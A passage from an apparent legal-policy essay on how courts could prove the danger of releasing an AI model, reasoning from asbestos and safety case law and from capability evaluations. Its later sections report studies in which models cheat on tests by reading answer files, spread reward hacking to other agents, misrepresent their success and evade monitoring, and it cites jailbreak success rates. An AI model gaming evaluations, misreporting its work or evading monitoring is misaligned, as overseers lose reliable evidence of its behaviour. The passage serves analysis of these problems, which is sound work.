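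In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), the inspector argued that the tribunal should consider only what he knew or could have known when he served the notice. An English court had accepted that argument in an earlier case, reasoning that an inspector may rightly fear a danger that later turns out not to exist. In the UK Supreme Court, Lady Black disagreed. She said the tribunal had to decide whether the metal was dangerous on the day of the notice, and could use any evidence that helped, including tests done months later. She considered the inspector fully justified, but the notice could not stand because there had been no risk.

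The case concerned an appeal against a safety notice, and a criminal court need not follow it. But the principle is sensible. If a statute makes actual risk part of the crime, both the developer and the prosecutor should be able to use later tests as evidence of whether the model was dangerous.

Later evidence has to be about the day of the release. Suppose that six months afterwards a researcher finds a phrase that switches off the model's safeguards. The weakness was there from the start, so it increased the actual risk by an amount that depends on how likely attackers were to find it. The discovery does not prove that the managers knew about the weakness, or that they should have known, if thousands of people had been trying to break the model and it took them six months. It would be different if any competent tester would have found the phrase in an afternoon. If somebody retrains the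 released model to make it more dangerous, the new version is poor evidence of what the original could do, although the developer may have had reason to expect the retraining.

A jury may struggle to use the researcher's discovery for one purpose and ignore it for the other, since people who know how things turned out tend to think the outcome was obvious beforehand.

### The developer who never tested

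A developer could also avoid learning anything, by not testing. English law on manslaughter shows how well that might work.

On 15 February 2012 Honey Rose, an optometrist in Ipswich, gave seven-year-old Vincent Barker a routine eye test and recorded no concerns. Photographs of his retinas, taken that morning and stored on the shop's computer, showed swelling of the optic nerve. In a specialist's opinion, the swelling would have led any competent optometrist to refer him urgently to hospital. Vincent died five months later from a build-up of fluid in the brain, which surgeons could have treated. A jury convicted Rose of gross negligence manslaughter, and she received a two-year suspended prison sentence.

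In *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed a conviction for gross negligence manslaughter. The crime requires a reasonably foreseeable, "serious and obvious" risk of death at the time of the breach of duty. The judges held that, in assessing whether the risk was foreseeable, a court may not consider what the defendant would have learned by doing the job properly. They worried that otherwise any professional who skipped a routine test could be guilty of manslaughter if the patient turned out to have a fatal condition. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, the mere possibility that an examination might reveal something life-threatening is not an obvious risk.

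The test remains objective, so a defendant cannot escape liability by being unusually slow to see what the known facts imply. But it considers only the facts the defendant knew at the time. In Rose's case, the decisive photographs did not count, even though they were on a computer in the same shop. 2 Hare Court (2017), a set of barristers' chambers, points out that the same law applies outside medicine, to deaths from poor health and safety.

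If a court applied this rule to AI, testing could make a developer's legal position worse. A developer that ran intrusion tests and got frightening results would have created evidence that the risk was foreseeable, while one that ran no tests could say it had no reason to expect any particular danger. Yet the untested model may be just as dangerous, or more so, because nobody knew which safeguards it needed.

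This defence has limits, and it works best for a developer that is careless in good faith. Under the guidance for prosecutors, failing to act can still be enough where there were other clear warnings, and AOP's *Appeal court quashes conviction of optometrist Honey Rose* (2017) reports that the judges mentioned "wilful blindness". A developer that has built a model to be good at software, and has read about what similar models can do, knows a good deal before it runs any intrusion tests. If an employee proposed the tests and a manager cancelled them for fear of the results, the prosecutor has a strong case.

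A legal duty to test would not be enough by itself. The defendant in *Rose* had a statutory duty to examine the inside of the eye, and the conviction was still overturned. An effective statute would make it a separate offence to release a model without the required tests, and would not require the prosecutor to prove what the tests would have shown. The penalty would have to be severe enough to stop a developer who suspects bad results from skipping the tests and accepting the punishment. Alternatively, the statute could treat a developer as knowing whatever the required tests would have revealed. This would reverse the rule in *Rose* for AI, and the prosecutor could then run the missing tests on the model afterwards.

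New York's original ban would have reduced the problem in another way, because it did not require proof of any mental state. If "unreasonable risk" meant actual risk, not knowing about the risk would not have helped the developer.

### What the developer's records prove

When a developer has tested its model, its records are the best evidence of what it knew, and their dates matter. Henderson Chambers' *R v Hawkins Dixon MPM North West Ltd* (2021), a commentary on a manslaughter case, explains that a risk assessment may have to be judged as of the day it was made. If it proposed precautions and the defendant had no reason to think that anyone would ignore them, there may have been no obvious risk of death at that point. Later events count only if the defendant knew or should have known of them. A manager who approved the hospital model believing it would ship with a certain filter is in a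 different position from one who learned the night before that the filter did not work.

The testers' internal report includes logs of what the model did when they asked it to break into a computer. These logs are evidence of the actual risk, and other experts can check them. The report also includes the testers' opinion that the model could disable a hospital, which is weaker evidence. In the Chevron case, Lady Black accepted that an inspector's opinion could help to show whether a risk existed, but better evidence outweighed it. The report proves what the managers knew only if they read it, or at least received it.

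The record of the launch decision is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was, unless it includes an analysis of the danger. It is better evidence of who knew what and why they went ahead, which matters when the legal question is whether the risk was justified. The record should also identify the exact version of the model and the safeguards released with it. Without those details, nobody can be sure that a later test covers the same system.

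Published safety reports call for more caution, because companies write them for customers and regulators. A reassuring report is therefore weak evidence that the model was safe. A company has little reason to exaggerate the dangers of its own product, so an alarming report is more persuasive, although some companies may exaggerate to advertise the product's power. A difference between the published report and the internal one may be the most revealing evidence. If the testers' warning about hospitals appears only in the internal version, somebody probably understood it well enough to remove it. This would be good evidence that the company knew of the danger, and in California or New York it might also support a claim that the published report was misleading.

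Warnings from employees are easy to overrate. In the Murray case, the prosecutor told the court about a report of a shooting only to explain why a police officer went to the building, not to prove that there had been a shooting. A prosecutor could use an email in which an engineer wrote "this will get people killed" in the same limited way, but would need the engineer's reasons, and preferably the data, to prove the danger itself. The court should also see the other emails. In a large company where staff speak freely, somebody will have objected to almost every launch, so a prosecutor can make an ordinary decision look reckless by picking out the one objection that fits the charge. Jurors may even blame a company for having analysed the risk.

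The most valuable record may be a copy of the model and its safeguards, exactly as released. Chevron won because it still had the metal. The panel the inspector had hit with the axe was the only one that nobody could assess.

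## How courts have proved illness that has not yet appeared

Doctors cannot test a healthy person who has breathed in asbestos to find out whether they will fall ill, whereas Chevron could settle the argument over its platform by testing the metal. Asbestos diseases usually appear 25 to 30 years after exposure begins. Courts have still had to decide how dangerous the exposure was, sometimes to set a criminal sentence and sometimes to decide whether a healthy person can claim money.

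### One doctor and 700 workers

Between 1990 and 1999, Joseph Thorn's company in upstate New York employed about 700 people to remove asbestos from buildings. The law required them to seal off the work area, wet the asbestos to keep fibres out of the air, and wear respirators. Thorn won contracts with low bids and saved money by ignoring these rules. His workers tore asbestos off pipes with little or no containment, and witnesses compared some sites to an indoor snowstorm. The company kept a computer file labelled "Fraud" for producing false medical clearances. A jury convicted Thorn of nine violations of the Clean Air Act and of conspiring to launder money.

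The danger to the workers mattered only to Thorn's sentence. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the judge had to raise the offence level by nine if the offence "resulted in a substantial likelihood of death or serious bodily injury". The prosecution called one expert on this, Stephen Levin, a specialist in occupational medicine at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Thorn* (2003) sets out Levin's reasoning in detail.

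Levin first assessed how much asbestos the workers had breathed. The company had falsified its exposure records, so he read the evidence and interviewed some of the workers. One of them, Angelo Billetts, had joined the company at 14 to cut the grass. He then spent about nine months slicing open bags of asbestos and emptying them into dumpsters, covered in dust and without a respirator.

Levin then turned from exposure to dose. The risks of lung scarring and cancer are proportional to the amount of asbestos a person inhales, and no safe dose is known for cancer. Even without a measurement, the risk can therefore be roughly estimated from a description of how thick the dust was, how long someone worked in it and what protection they wore.

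Levin relied on studies of other asbestos workers to estimate the risk of disease from a given dose. In one, a month of exposure nearly doubled the likelihood of dying from an asbestos-related disease. He also testified that asbestos alone multiplies the risk of lung cancer by five, and that the risk is far higher for heavy smokers. About 90% of Thorn's workers smoked.

Levin then predicted that it was a "virtual certainty" that some of the workers would develop an asbestos-related disease, and said some would probably get cancer. He also said Billetts's chance of escaping lung scarring was "virtually nil", even if he had been exposed for only a third of each working day. Under cross-examination, Levin accepted that three or four exposures to dust clouds in a year might not be enough for a confident prediction about one person, but the workers he had interviewed had described far more than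 that.

The trial judge refused the increase because he thought the evidence too uncertain to show that anyone had suffered a serious injury. He also noted that many of the workers had willingly taken part in the scheme. He sentenced Thorn to 65 months in prison, although the probation department had calculated a minimum of 235. The appeal judges held that he had applied the wrong test, because the guideline required only a likelihood of injury and protected willing workers too.

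The judges in *Thorn* defined "substantial likelihood" as "considerably more likely", a phrase from cases about court orders made before a full trial, where it meant that a party was considerably more likely to win than to lose. But the judges compared the workers' risk with the risk they would have run if the company had obeyed the law, since removing asbestos is hazardous even when everyone follows the rules. The two comparisons can give opposite answers. If a violation raises the chance of disease from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, disease is considerably more likely than it would have been with lawful work, but it is still unlikely. Levin's evidence was strong enough to satisfy either reading, so the judges did not have to choose. A statute on AI should specify which comparison applies.

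The judges concluded that "at least one, if not several" of the workers would probably become seriously ill. This is much easier to prove than that a particular person will become ill, because even a small risk to each of 700 people can make at least one death among them very likely.

Thorn's case is still a weak precedent for an endangerment trial. The jury convicted him of breaking detailed safety rules, and at sentencing the prosecution only had to show that the danger was more likely than not. If danger is an element of the crime, the prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Thorn also called no expert to answer Levin. A competent one could have challenged the dose estimates, which were based on workers' memories, or questioned how closely the workers in the studies resembled Thorn's.

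When the case came back to the trial judge, he imposed the increase as instructed, making the new sentence 168 months, but said he had found Levin's testimony "unconvincing and too speculative". In *United States v. Thorn* (2006), the Second Circuit stood by its ruling, although it sent the case back again over other parts of the sentence. It reasoned that the trial judge had objected to what Levin said and not to how he said it, so the appeal judges could assess the testimony just as well from the transcript. That reasoning is fair on appeal, but the trial judge had heard Levin in person, with no opposing expert, and had doubts even under the lower standard of proof. In a trial where danger was part of the charge, a juror with the same doubts would have had good reason to acquit.

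### Proving a leak instead of an illness

Some rules let prosecutors prove a simpler fact instead of predicting illness. Eric Ho, who ran a produce company in Houston, bought an abandoned hospital that he knew contained asbestos. A licensed firm offered to remove it for $325,000. Ho instead used at least ten untrained workers, who scraped the asbestos off dry. When a city inspector stopped the job, Ho told them to work at night. The project ended after Ho told a man to wash down the building using a line that turned out to carry gas, causing an explosion that burned four people and blew a hole in the wall.

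One charge against Ho was an endangerment offence, knowingly releasing asbestos into the air and so placing another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The judge dismissed this charge before trial. The jury convicted Ho of breaking the rules on asbestos work and failing to notify the authorities.

The parties in *United States v. Ho* (2002) disagreed at sentencing about whether asbestos had repeatedly escaped from a building. The Fifth Circuit found an "avalanche of facts" showing that it had. Wind had blown through open doors and windows for weeks, an inspector had found asbestos on an outside door frame, and an explosion that moved bricks would certainly have moved dust. Ho argued that the prosecution also had to prove "actual environmental contamination". The judges disagreed. Under the sentencing guideline, a court presumes contamination once the prosecution has proved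 a discharge, so nobody had to estimate how many people would fall ill.

Legislators could write a similar rule for AI, for example by penalizing the release of any model that gives working help with listed intrusion tasks. The prosecutor in the hospital case would then need to prove only what the model did, which is far easier than predicting an attack. But the rule would also punish developers whose models endangered nobody, perhaps because the same help was already easy to find elsewhere.

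### Ninety deaths in 100,000

English courts have worked with an actual figure. Squibb Group, a demolition contractor, knocked down parts of a London school in 2012 without properly checking the asbestos survey. A jury convicted the company of failing to protect its employees but acquitted it of failing to protect others, such as the school's staff and pupils. Squibb admitted that people had been exposed to asbestos, and the trial was about whether it had taken all reasonably practicable precautions. To decide that, the jury had to weigh the size of the risk against the effort of reducing it. This could explain the split verdict, since the employees who did the demolition faced a much greater risk than anyone else. The judge then had to assess the risk himself to set the fine.

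The English guideline required a judge to assess how serious the possible harm was and how likely. Everyone agreed that a fatal disease belonged in the most serious category. The trial judge treated the likelihood as medium and fined the company £400,000. But Squibb's expert had estimated that if 100,000 people were exposed as its employees had been, about 90 would die. For comparison, smoking kills about 20,000 in 100,000 smokers, and 40 years of construction work kills 500 to 600 in 100,000 workers. The prosecution called no expert to dispute the estimate or offer another.

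In *R v. Squibb Group Ltd* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that the likelihood of harm was low and cut the fine to £190,000. The judges said that a court cannot rationally assess this kind of risk by "supposition, impression or imagination", and should use scientific evidence if it can. Squibb's expert had admitted that his estimate was very rough, and the judges agreed, but they thought a rough estimate was better than none. According to 2 Hare Court, the court endorsed the same approach soon afterwards in a case against a company called Faltec.

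*Squibb* and *Thorn* had opposite results, but in both cases the trial judge rejected the only expert evidence without a good reason, and the appeal judges reinstated it. A prosecutor in an AI case should therefore not rely on alarming documents alone. If the developer's expert gives an estimate that nobody rebuts, it may decide the case. Neither appeal shows what happens when two qualified experts give very different estimates, which is much more likely in an AI case.

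The two cases also differ in how much asbestos people breathed and how many people breathed it. Squibb's main demolition work lasted less than two weeks, while some of Thorn's employees worked in clouds of dust for years. If each person's risk of dying is 90 in 100,000, the chance that at least one person dies is about 1.8% in a group of 20 and about 47% in a group of 700. A court that looks only at each person's risk would treat the two groups alike.

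### Compensation for a risk

Civil courts have been more reluctant to act before anyone is ill. Between 1964 and 1973 the Velsicol Chemical Corporation buried 300,000 drums of liquid chemical waste at a landfill in Tennessee. Chemicals, including two known carcinogens, leaked into the wells that local people drank from. The residents sued, and the trial judge awarded five of them damages that included money for their increased risk of cancer and other diseases.

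In *Sterling v. Velsicol Chemical Corporation* (1988), the residents had very few measurements from the early years, so their experts built a computer model of the groundwater to calculate when the chemicals reached the wells. Velsicol challenged the method, but the Sixth Circuit accepted it because the experts had built and tested the model carefully, partly with data from Velsicol's own consultants. The court also let the residents prove as a group that the chemicals could cause the kinds of illness they complained of. Each resident then had to prove their own injuries.

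The award for future cancer failed at this second stage. The trial judge had put the increased risk at 25% to 30%. Tennessee law required a person claiming for a future illness to show that it was more likely than not to occur, and the appeal judges called anything less "a mere possibility or speculation".

That phrase would be misleading if a defence lawyer quoted it in an AI case, because a 25% chance of cancer is higher than the chance that the revolver fires. The judges in *Sterling* refused to make Velsicol pay for illnesses that would probably never occur, but they did not say that the water was safe.

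Some people who are still healthy ask only that the polluter pay for regular check-ups, so that doctors can catch any disease early. Lawyers call this medical monitoring, and American courts disagree about whether to allow it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected such a claim by a healthy railway worker in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997). Bexis (2023), a blogger who writes from the defence side, quotes the Court's concern that "tens of millions" of people might have had exposures that would justify some testing. New Hampshire's highest court also rejected medical monitoring in 2023, holding that "an increased risk of harm is not an injury" in a negligence case, as Inside Class Actions reports. Vermont allows these claims by statute. Jenner & Block's *Vermont Joins Growing Number of States Allowing Medical Monitoring* lists what a healthy person must prove there, including an exposure greater than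 the general population's, a resulting increase in the risk of a serious disease, and a medical need for the tests.

Even courts open to medical monitoring claims require more than a theoretical risk. In *Hirsch v. CSX Transportation*, a case about dioxin, the claimants' expert proposed monitoring for anyone whose dose carried at least half of a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. Jenner & Block's *Speculative One-In-A-Million Risk Deemed Insufficient For Medical Monitoring Claim* (2011) reports that the Sixth Circuit rejected the claim and said the risk "borders on legal insignificance".

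Recent decisions are somewhat friendlier to claimants. Lee Ann Sommerville lived near a West Virginia plant that she alleged had released ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. She was not ill, but she sued for the cost of medical monitoring. In August 2025 a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit let her case go ahead, though she still has to prove her claim. Lowenstein Sandler's *4th Circuit holds exposure to contaminants is a sufficient injury* explains that the exposure itself counted as a present injury, at least where the claimant needs monitoring now. Mealey's' *Split 4th Circuit Reverses, Says Plaintiff Has Standing In EtO Injury Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the majority also rejected all the trial judge's reasons for excluding her expert.

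A year later, the Georgia Supreme Court considered claims over a September 2024 chemical fire that led authorities to order more than 17,000 people to evacuate. It declined to decide whether Georgia allows medical monitoring at all. Mealey's *Ga. High Court Clarifies Equitable Relief Without Opining On Medical Monitoring* (2026) reports that the lack of a physical injury does not automatically defeat such a claim. But the claimants must first show a legally recognized injury, and according to Alston & Bird's *Georgia Supreme Court Leaves Medical Monitoring Question Open* (2026), a threatened injury must be imminent, not a "mere apprehension".

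### When risk doubles

Courts also use statistics about groups when a person is already ill but the cause is unknown. If a man who smoked and worked with dangerous chemicals gets bladder cancer, no test can show whether the smoking or the chemicals caused it. English courts sometimes decide such cases by asking whether the chemicals at least doubled his risk, and a claimant named Cookson won on this basis in 2007. The Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy's *Statistics and probability for advocates* (2019) describes the rule and the controversy over it.

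Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 people get a disease without an exposure and 25 in 10,000 get it with the exposure. The relative risk is 25 divided by 10, or 2.5. Of the 25 exposed people who fall ill, 15 would not have done so without the exposure, so the chance that it caused any one of their illnesses is 60%. If the relative risk is *R*, the share of cases among exposed people that are due to the exposure is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which exceeds 50% when *R* exceeds 2.

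| Cases per 10,000 without exposure | Cases per 10,000 with exposure | Relative risk | Share of cases due to exposure | Extra cases per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 1.8 | 44% | 8 |
| 10 | 25 | 2.5 | 60% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 | 33% | 500 |

The rule assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the claimant is typical of the people in the studies. Lord Nicholls, a British judge, pointed out that statistics about other patients cannot show whether a particular patient would have followed the trend. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, do not treat a relative risk above 2 as proof of causation. A Texas court that used the rule in 1997 said that it was not a "litmus test" and that other evidence matters.

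Doubling is the wrong measure for an endangerment offence because it does not show how much risk was added. In the table, the exposure in the last row does not double the risk, but it makes far more people ill than the one that does. The guide gives the example of a newspaper that reported a 70% increase in thyroid cancer among women after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The starting risk was only about 0.77%, so the increase would bring it to about 1.3%. If a prosecutor told a jury that the AI model had doubled the risk of a deadly attack on a hospital, the jurors would need to know whether the risk had gone from one in ten to one in five or from one in a billion to two in a billion.

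### From asbestos to AI

A prosecutor in the hospital case could use a group forecast, as in *Thorn*. She would need to prove a sufficient risk that an attack would succeed at at least one of the hospitals the model's users could reach. She would not have to name the hospital that attackers would have chosen or the patients who would have died.

She could also use something like a dose. For a model, this might be the number of people who tried to get help with an intrusion, how often they got past the safeguards, and how useful the answers were. The developer's logs may record this more accurately than Thorn's workers remembered the dust. Total use is a poor measure of dose because it includes harmless conversations, such as those about spreadsheets. If the logs do not go back far enough, an expert could try to reconstruct the missing figures, as the residents' experts did in *Sterling*,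 and the other side could check the method.

The expert will have difficulty estimating harm from dose. Levin could do this because researchers had followed asbestos workers for decades and counted the deaths. AI models that can give serious help with computer intrusion are only a few years old, so no such long-term record exists. Laboratory tests can show what help a model gives, but not how many users will turn that help into a successful attack.

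Counting future attacks may not solve the problem either, because the causes keep changing. Asbestos damaged lungs in the same way in 1999 as in 1960, but attackers learn new methods, hospitals repair their systems, and developers replace their models every few months. A rate of attacks observed with last year's model could be much too high or much too low for this year's.

Attacks are also less independent of one another than illnesses are. One worker's lung cancer does not cause another's, so an expert can reasonably multiply up from individual risks after allowing for how much each person breathed in. But an attacker who finds a way past a model's safeguards can post it online, and many hospitals may use the same vulnerable software. The guide for advocates warns that experts must show that events are independent before multiplying their probabilities. Its example is Sally Clark, an English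 mother convicted of murdering her two baby sons. A witness at her trial took the chance of one unexplained cot death in a family like hers, about 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million. But a shared genetic or environmental cause could have made a second death much more likely after the first. A court quashed her conviction in 2003, mainly because of medical evidence that the defence had never seen.

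With AI, somebody also has to decide to do harm. Bloomberg Law's *Union Carbide, Covestro Set to Face Medical Monitoring Suit* (2025) reports that the judges in *Sommerville* relied on a similar distinction, finding that the plaintiff was not suing over a "speculative threat" that depended on a third party. She had already breathed the gas, and only her body's response was uncertain. The patients in the hospital case have not been exposed to anything yet, and may never be, because that depends on an attacker choosing their hospital. Experts can still forecast crimes that depend on other people's choices. Insurers do this when they price burglary cover, but they have records of many burglaries.

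## What tests of an AI system can show

The prosecutor in the hospital case has no records comparable to an insurer's records of past burglaries, so tests will provide much of her evidence about the model. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, including whether it can perform harmful tasks. The developer's testers ran one before the release, and either side could pay for more before the trial.

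### How testers build an evaluation

Testers first need a task that can stand in for the harm they are worried about. They cannot attack a working hospital, so they might build a copy of its network and hide a file in it that only a successful intruder could read. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses both narrow tasks that each assess a specific skill and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself.

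The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to draw out the system's full ability. They write the instructions, give the model tools such as a command line, and decide how long it can work. If they do this badly, the model fails at tasks it could have done, and the test makes it seem safer than it is. AISI limits how many tokens (small pieces of text) a model can use in a test, but an attacker with enough money could exceed that limit. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without the limit, models would succeed so often that AISI could no longer reliably calculate one of its main measures of ability.

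Testers repeat a task because a model can respond differently to the same instructions. In AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model completed a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The two successes prove that the model can do it, but ten attempts are too few to show how often, since the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

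When a test is scored by whether a model finds a hidden file, the model can pass by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited the logs. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answer from the testing equipment. NIST, the American standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when a model relies on information that it would not have in the real setting. The developer's lawyers would argue for the lower score, and they would usually be right, because a real target, such as a hospital network, has no answer file for the model to read.

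Testers need something to compare the result with, such as people doing the same task with a search engine. Without a comparison, a test may show what the model can do but not its uplift, which is how much having the model increases a person's chance of success.

### Knowledge, action and safeguards

The easiest evidence to gather is a score on a benchmark of questions with known answers. One such benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical laboratory problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on it. Such a score proves that the model has rare knowledge, but not that a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or manage the practical work. In the hospital case, a high score on questions about computer intrusion would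 have been a good reason for the developer to run harder tests, but would not have proved much by itself.

Agent tasks, in which the model uses tools and acts on its own, are stronger evidence. If a model has broken into a simulated network, the prosecutor doesn't need an expert's opinion that it could. The developer can still argue that the simulation was too easy, particularly if nobody was defending the network. If the testers switched off the safeguards, the developer can also argue that the public could not necessarily have got the model to do the same thing. A failed agent task is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the ability or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out.

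Tests of the safeguards measure how often people can get past them. The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It puts the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, at least one of 50 attempts at 1.4% each would succeed about half the time.

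Gray Swan also runs public competitions to break safeguards. In one set of results, only 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. The developer would cite the 2.8% and the prosecutor the 26%. The prosecutor's figure is closer to what a determined attacker can do, although these participants had 26 models to try and the hospital case concerns only one. Neither figure shows whether the answers participants got were correct or useful.

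### Trials with and without the model

A controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare how well the two groups do.

The best-known null result comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial held in a Massachusetts biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 beginners had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had leading AI models and the internet, and the others had only the internet. The staff who judged the work did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

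This study would strongly support a defence lawyer's case, because the researchers registered their main measure in advance and found no significant benefit from the models, even with the safety filters off. A prosecutor could answer that very few people in either group finished, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The people with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold uplift but leaves a twofold one plausible.

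In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reexamined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 31 of them used the wrong materials or method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A developer that released a model in 2026 therefore could not safely rely on the null result.

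Other biology studies have found large effects, but on different tasks. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, though writing such a plan is easier than carrying it out.

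Zhang and colleagues tested 57 biology novices only on problems that people could solve at a computer. AI raised the share of correct answers from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the percentages is about 3.4.

In the same study, the models working alone often did better than the people using them, because the users didn't draw out all that the models could do. The developer could argue that real beginners get much less out of a model than its test scores suggest. The prosecutor could reply that a practised attacker would get more than these volunteers did. Most participants with AI also showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

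The trial closest to the hospital case is one that AISI commissioned from RAND, a research organization. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues asked 157 people to attempt three simulated attacks and gave half of the participants AI tools (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, completion rates with AI were 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among more technical participants, but the trial's estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, which slowed them down.

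A retest with newer models weakened that reassurance. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, running models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The trial's participants had used 2025 models as chatbots, so the improvement came from some mixture of newer models and better elicitation. The retest had no new volunteers or comparison group, so it was not a second trial, and nobody was defending the target systems. It is still much better evidence than the trial about what a model released in mid-2026 could do. The developer might answer that its own model added little if Claude Code was already available, which is an argument about the baseline rather than the test.

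Expert-quality answers don't always produce uplift either. Amazon tested a model before release by asking 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026) had defined material uplift beforehand as an improvement that was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

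Only the radiological plans met that test. Yet the experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than a specialist's in 69% of the chemical cases. One of those answers would look frightening to a jury, but the chemical plans as a whole did not improve enough on what people managed with a search engine. The experts' scores are also predictions, since nobody carried out the plans.

### What a clean result rules out

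Suppose the developer in the hospital case had tested its safeguards 300 times and they had worked every time. The defence would call this a perfect record. A short calculation shows how much it proves.

Let *p* be the chance that the safeguards fail in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, this limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

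| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 3 million | About one in a million |

A test with 300 clean runs excludes only failure rates above about 1%. If 10,000 people a year seriously tried to get help with an intrusion, and each tried once, a 1% failure rate would mean that 100 of them succeeded. The prosecutor could fairly say that the perfect record does not rule this out. But she could not say that the failure rate *is* 1%, because a perfect safeguard would also produce 300 clean runs. The 1% limit shows how uncertain the developer was about the failure rate, and that uncertainty alone does not prove that the deployment was dangerous.

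Runs are seldom independent, which makes the true upper limit higher. Testers often write a few prompts and repeat each one many times. If they run ten prompts 30 times each, and the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, they have only ten independent results, and the upper limit is about 26%.

Models can also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, some of them in networks of 256. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. A developer that had tested such agents one at a time could have recorded hundreds of runs without cheating and learned very little about how they behave in teams.

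The runs may be unrepresentative too. The formula assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what the model will face, but attackers look for prompts that work and share them. A thousand polite requests for help with a break-in would be a poor sample of what attackers try, even if the model refused them all.

### Cheating rates and the chance of harm

Even an accurate failure rate is not a probability of harm. Gray Swan, for example, tests how often AI agents cheat to complete a task, such as by tampering with the program that scores it. This is called "reward hacking". The tests cover 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

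These percentages describe behaviour in 25 scenarios that Gray Swan chose. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, but would have scored zero if Gray Swan had left that scenario out. The consequences of cheating also vary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. This would inconvenience the other team but probably wouldn't injure anyone. A model that cheats in 62.8% of runs while tidying files could be less dangerous than one that cheats in 0.8% of runs while controlling drug pumps.

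A prosecutor's best argument from the 62.8% figure would be that the same habit of cheating could do real damage where more is at stake, as the headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) suggests. She could add that a competitor's model cheated in fewer than 1% of runs, so the problem was avoidable. The argument is reasonable for a model that will run equipment by itself, but weak in the hospital case, where the fear is that the model will do exactly what an intruder asks.

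A developer whose system cheated in 0.8% of test runs would present that rate as proof of care. The prosecutor could respond that, at the same rate, a million similar tasks would include about 8,000 cheats. But she would need evidence that real tasks resemble the test scenarios, and separate evidence of what the cheating leads to.

Records of real use can show how AI systems behave in situations that nobody designed as tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from the research group Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring about as often. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so they are not a random sample of all users.

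### Models that recognize a test

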